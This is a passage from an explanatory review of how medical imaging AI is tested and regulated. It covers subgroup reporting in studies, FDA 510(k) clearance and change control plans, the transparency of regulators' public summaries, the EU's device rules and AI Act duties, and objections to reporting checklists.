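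Later studies were not significantly more likely to include subgroup results. The odds rose by an estimated 4% a year, with a confidence interval from a 4% fall to a 13% rise. Manufacturer-funded studies were about as likely to include these results as other studies. It is therefore less convincing that companies deliberately hide the results than that researchers generally don't do the analysis, although the intervals are too wide to rule out some effect of funding.

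Publishing the numbers helps only if there are enough ill patients. Walston and colleagues examined 21 tuberculosis datasets and judged 14 of them (67%) likely to be too small to compare men and women. Overall size was a poor guide, since one dataset had 3,047 patients but only about five with tuberculosis, a prevalence of 0.2%. At that prevalence, a study would need roughly 85,000 patients of each sex to compare them.

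Even with the datasets that passed, a study could miss a gap in sensitivity of less than ten percentage points. One author did the review's searching and screening, and the underlying studies may contain some unreported subgroup results, but neither limitation is likely to change the overall picture. More importantly, the review counted only analyses by sex, age and race or ethnicity. It would not have counted a study for comparing patients with and without chest drains, and the studies it did count might not have considered drains.

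### What the FDA requires

A company that wants to sell imaging AI in the United States usually needs clearance from the FDA through a route called 510(k). The company has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market. The new product must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions about safety or effectiveness. A company can therefore compare new fracture-detection software with an older fracture detector, and it often doesn't need to show that patients do better with the new software.

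*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counted 1,080 radiology submissions among the 1,394 on the FDA's lists of AI devices up to April 2026. Nearly all had gone through 510(k) review. The FDA had recently rejected a petition to exempt computer-aided detection software from this review.

Comparing a new device with an older one is quick and gives regulators a clear benchmark, but the older device may never have been tested on the patients who most need it. For example, if an older pneumothorax detector relied on chest drains in the images, a new one could match its overall sensitivity and have the same fault.

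In its guidance on computer-aided detection, the FDA recommends breaking results down by factors that may affect performance, such as lesion size, lesion type or scanning protocol. Its draft guidance from January 2025 recommends that developers of AI devices report results for relevant subgroups of patients. But guidance isn't binding, and a company may satisfy the law in another way. Walston and colleagues stress that neither FDA clearance nor the European CE mark shows that a product is safe and unbiased for particular groups.

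A company that changes its software after clearance normally needs a new FDA submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, US law has also let companies submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the intended changes, the tests each new version must pass, and the risks and benefits. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can release versions that comply with it without another submission.

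A company could use such a plan to protect subgroups, for example by committing to withhold any update that lowers sensitivity for untreated pneumothorax, even if overall sensitivity rises. Few products have a plan so far. The review of these plans found 34 radiology AI devices with one. The FDA had cleared 22 of them in 2025, after it issued final guidance in December 2024. Most planned changes were retraining on new data, compatibility with more equipment or improvements to the algorithm.

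The review scored each plan's public documentation from 0 to 8 against the FDA's guidance, and the average score was 5. None of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or stated how far performance could drift before the company had to retrain the model. The FDA's database and the device's summary disagreed for nine of the 34 devices, and the reviewers had to resolve the discrepancies by hand. The companies may have given the FDA more detail in confidence, but hospitals can't see those commitments or plan around them.

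### What regulators' public documents disclose

The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for most cleared devices. According to AuntMinnie's *Do AI validation studies leave out key information?*, a study of 151 imaging algorithms cleared between 2008 and 2021 found that 64.2% of the summaries reported testing on clinical data, but only 4% gave the participants' demographics. Bissoto and colleagues cite a later review of AI devices of all kinds, in which fewer than 4% provided information on race or ethnicity, fewer than 19% on age groups and fewer than 1% on socioeconomic factors.

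Japan's documents are no better. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* examined the package inserts of 20 approved products, and none gave performance by age, sex or ethnicity. Three gave results by scanner manufacturer. One of those three products, a lung nodule detector, had a sensitivity of 65% on GE scanners and 69% on Canon scanners, and produced 1.3 to 2.0 false alarms per patient, depending on the manufacturer. A hospital could use those figures to estimate its own workload, but the other 17 products provided nothing similar.

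Companies submit much more to regulators than regulators publish, so a company may have done a test even if the result is missing from the public summary. But a doctor or patient who can't see the result is in much the same position as if nobody had done the test.

AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that a third of radiology trials excluded pregnant patients and that almost all trials excluded children. It advises hospitals to ask vendors who was excluded and whether the patients tested resemble the hospital's own.

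The same article describes a proposal by MIT Critical Data, a research group, for collecting evidence in three phases. Before clearance, companies would test on diverse stored data and be required to report demographics. Around the time of clearance, they would study at least 500 patients in routine care. After clearance, they would run trials at several centres with at least 2,000 patients and subgroup analyses planned in advance.

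This would be a large improvement, but 2,000 patients may still be too few to measure sensitivity precisely in smaller groups. At 10% prevalence, 200 of them would have the disease, and a group making up a tenth of those would have only 20. If the system detected 18 of the 20, the 95% Wilson interval for its sensitivity would run from 70% to 97%. It would be better to require a minimum number of ill patients in each important group than a minimum total.

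### What the European Union requires

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires a notified body, which is an independent organisation, to assess most diagnostic software before the manufacturer can add the CE mark. The manufacturer has to supply clinical evidence for the intended use, but the regulation requires a public summary of safety and performance only for implants and the highest-risk class of device. Most imaging AI belongs to neither category, so European hospitals often have less official information about it than American ones.

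The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, adds duties specific to AI. It treats medical software as high-risk if a notified body has to assess it. The most relevant duties are these:

- Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.
- Developers must manage how they label and clean the data, examine it for biases that could affect health or lead to discrimination, and take steps to correct them.
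- Instructions for use must include, where appropriate, the system's performance for specific groups of people.
- Developers may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and they apply safeguards.

These are legal obligations, and a regulator could cite the first to object to the chest drain dataset, which poorly represents an emergency department. Someone would still have to count the images that show drains, and the notified body would have a lot of discretion in interpreting words such as "sufficiently" and "appropriate".

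The Act as adopted was to apply these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028 at the latest. As of late 2026, no imaging product has had to meet them. Products already on sale when the duties take effect will be exempt unless the manufacturer significantly changes their design, so hospitals could keep using older software that never had to comply.

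### Objections and replies

Many researchers see checklists as box-ticking, and White, Yaxley and colleagues (2026) partly agree in *Transparent reporting is central to reproducible radiological AI research*. They find that authors often leave reporting until they write the manuscript, by which time they have lost much of the detail. A developer who first opens CLAIM just before submission can't report results by treatment if nobody recorded the treatment. White and colleagues want researchers to document their methods from the start, and journals to make standards mandatory and apply them consistently. Radiology journals rarely require an AI-specific standard, according to research that Koçak and colleagues cite.

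The number of standards makes them harder to follow. *Critical Appraisal Tools for Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Studies* lists at least eight checklists and guidelines from 2020, including CLAIM and CONSORT-AI. White and colleagues call for shared principles across them. A journal could also improve reporting a lot by enforcing only a few items, such as the source of the labels, results by subgroup and an analysis of errors. An editor can check these in a few minutes, and they are harder to satisfy with a stock sentence than most other items.

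Cost is a more serious problem, especially for hospitals. Walston and colleagues note that leading journals prefer novel work to another test of an existing product, so such tests are often published in expensive open-access journals. They suggest partnerships or shared testing laboratories, and would welcome more studies funded by manufacturers. Some of the most useful checks are fairly cheap, such as labelling chest drains only in the test set.

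Companies may also object that detailed reports would reveal trade secrets. Alderman and colleagues accept that transparency can conflict with commercial interests, but reply that a company can describe its data without sharing them. For example, a company can publish its model's sensitivity for patients over 80 without giving competitors the scans or the model. If the result reveals a weakness, though, the company may lose a sale to a competitor that never looked for the same weakness and so has none to report. Voluntary standards can't remove that disadvantage, which is a good reason for regulators to require the same subgroup results from every company.

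Some hospitals don't have the demographic data. Patients may decline to give their ethnicity, and in some countries clinics don't routinely record it. Walston and colleagues consider it impractical to require every study to collect more data, so they propose that researchers clearly label what is unknown and run a second test on a benchmark dataset that includes the missing characteristics and has enough patients in each group. A performance gap between groups on the benchmark would be a reason to look more closely at the hospital's own patients. Finding no gap would be only limited reassurance, since the benchmark's patients, scanners and labels may all differ from the hospital's.
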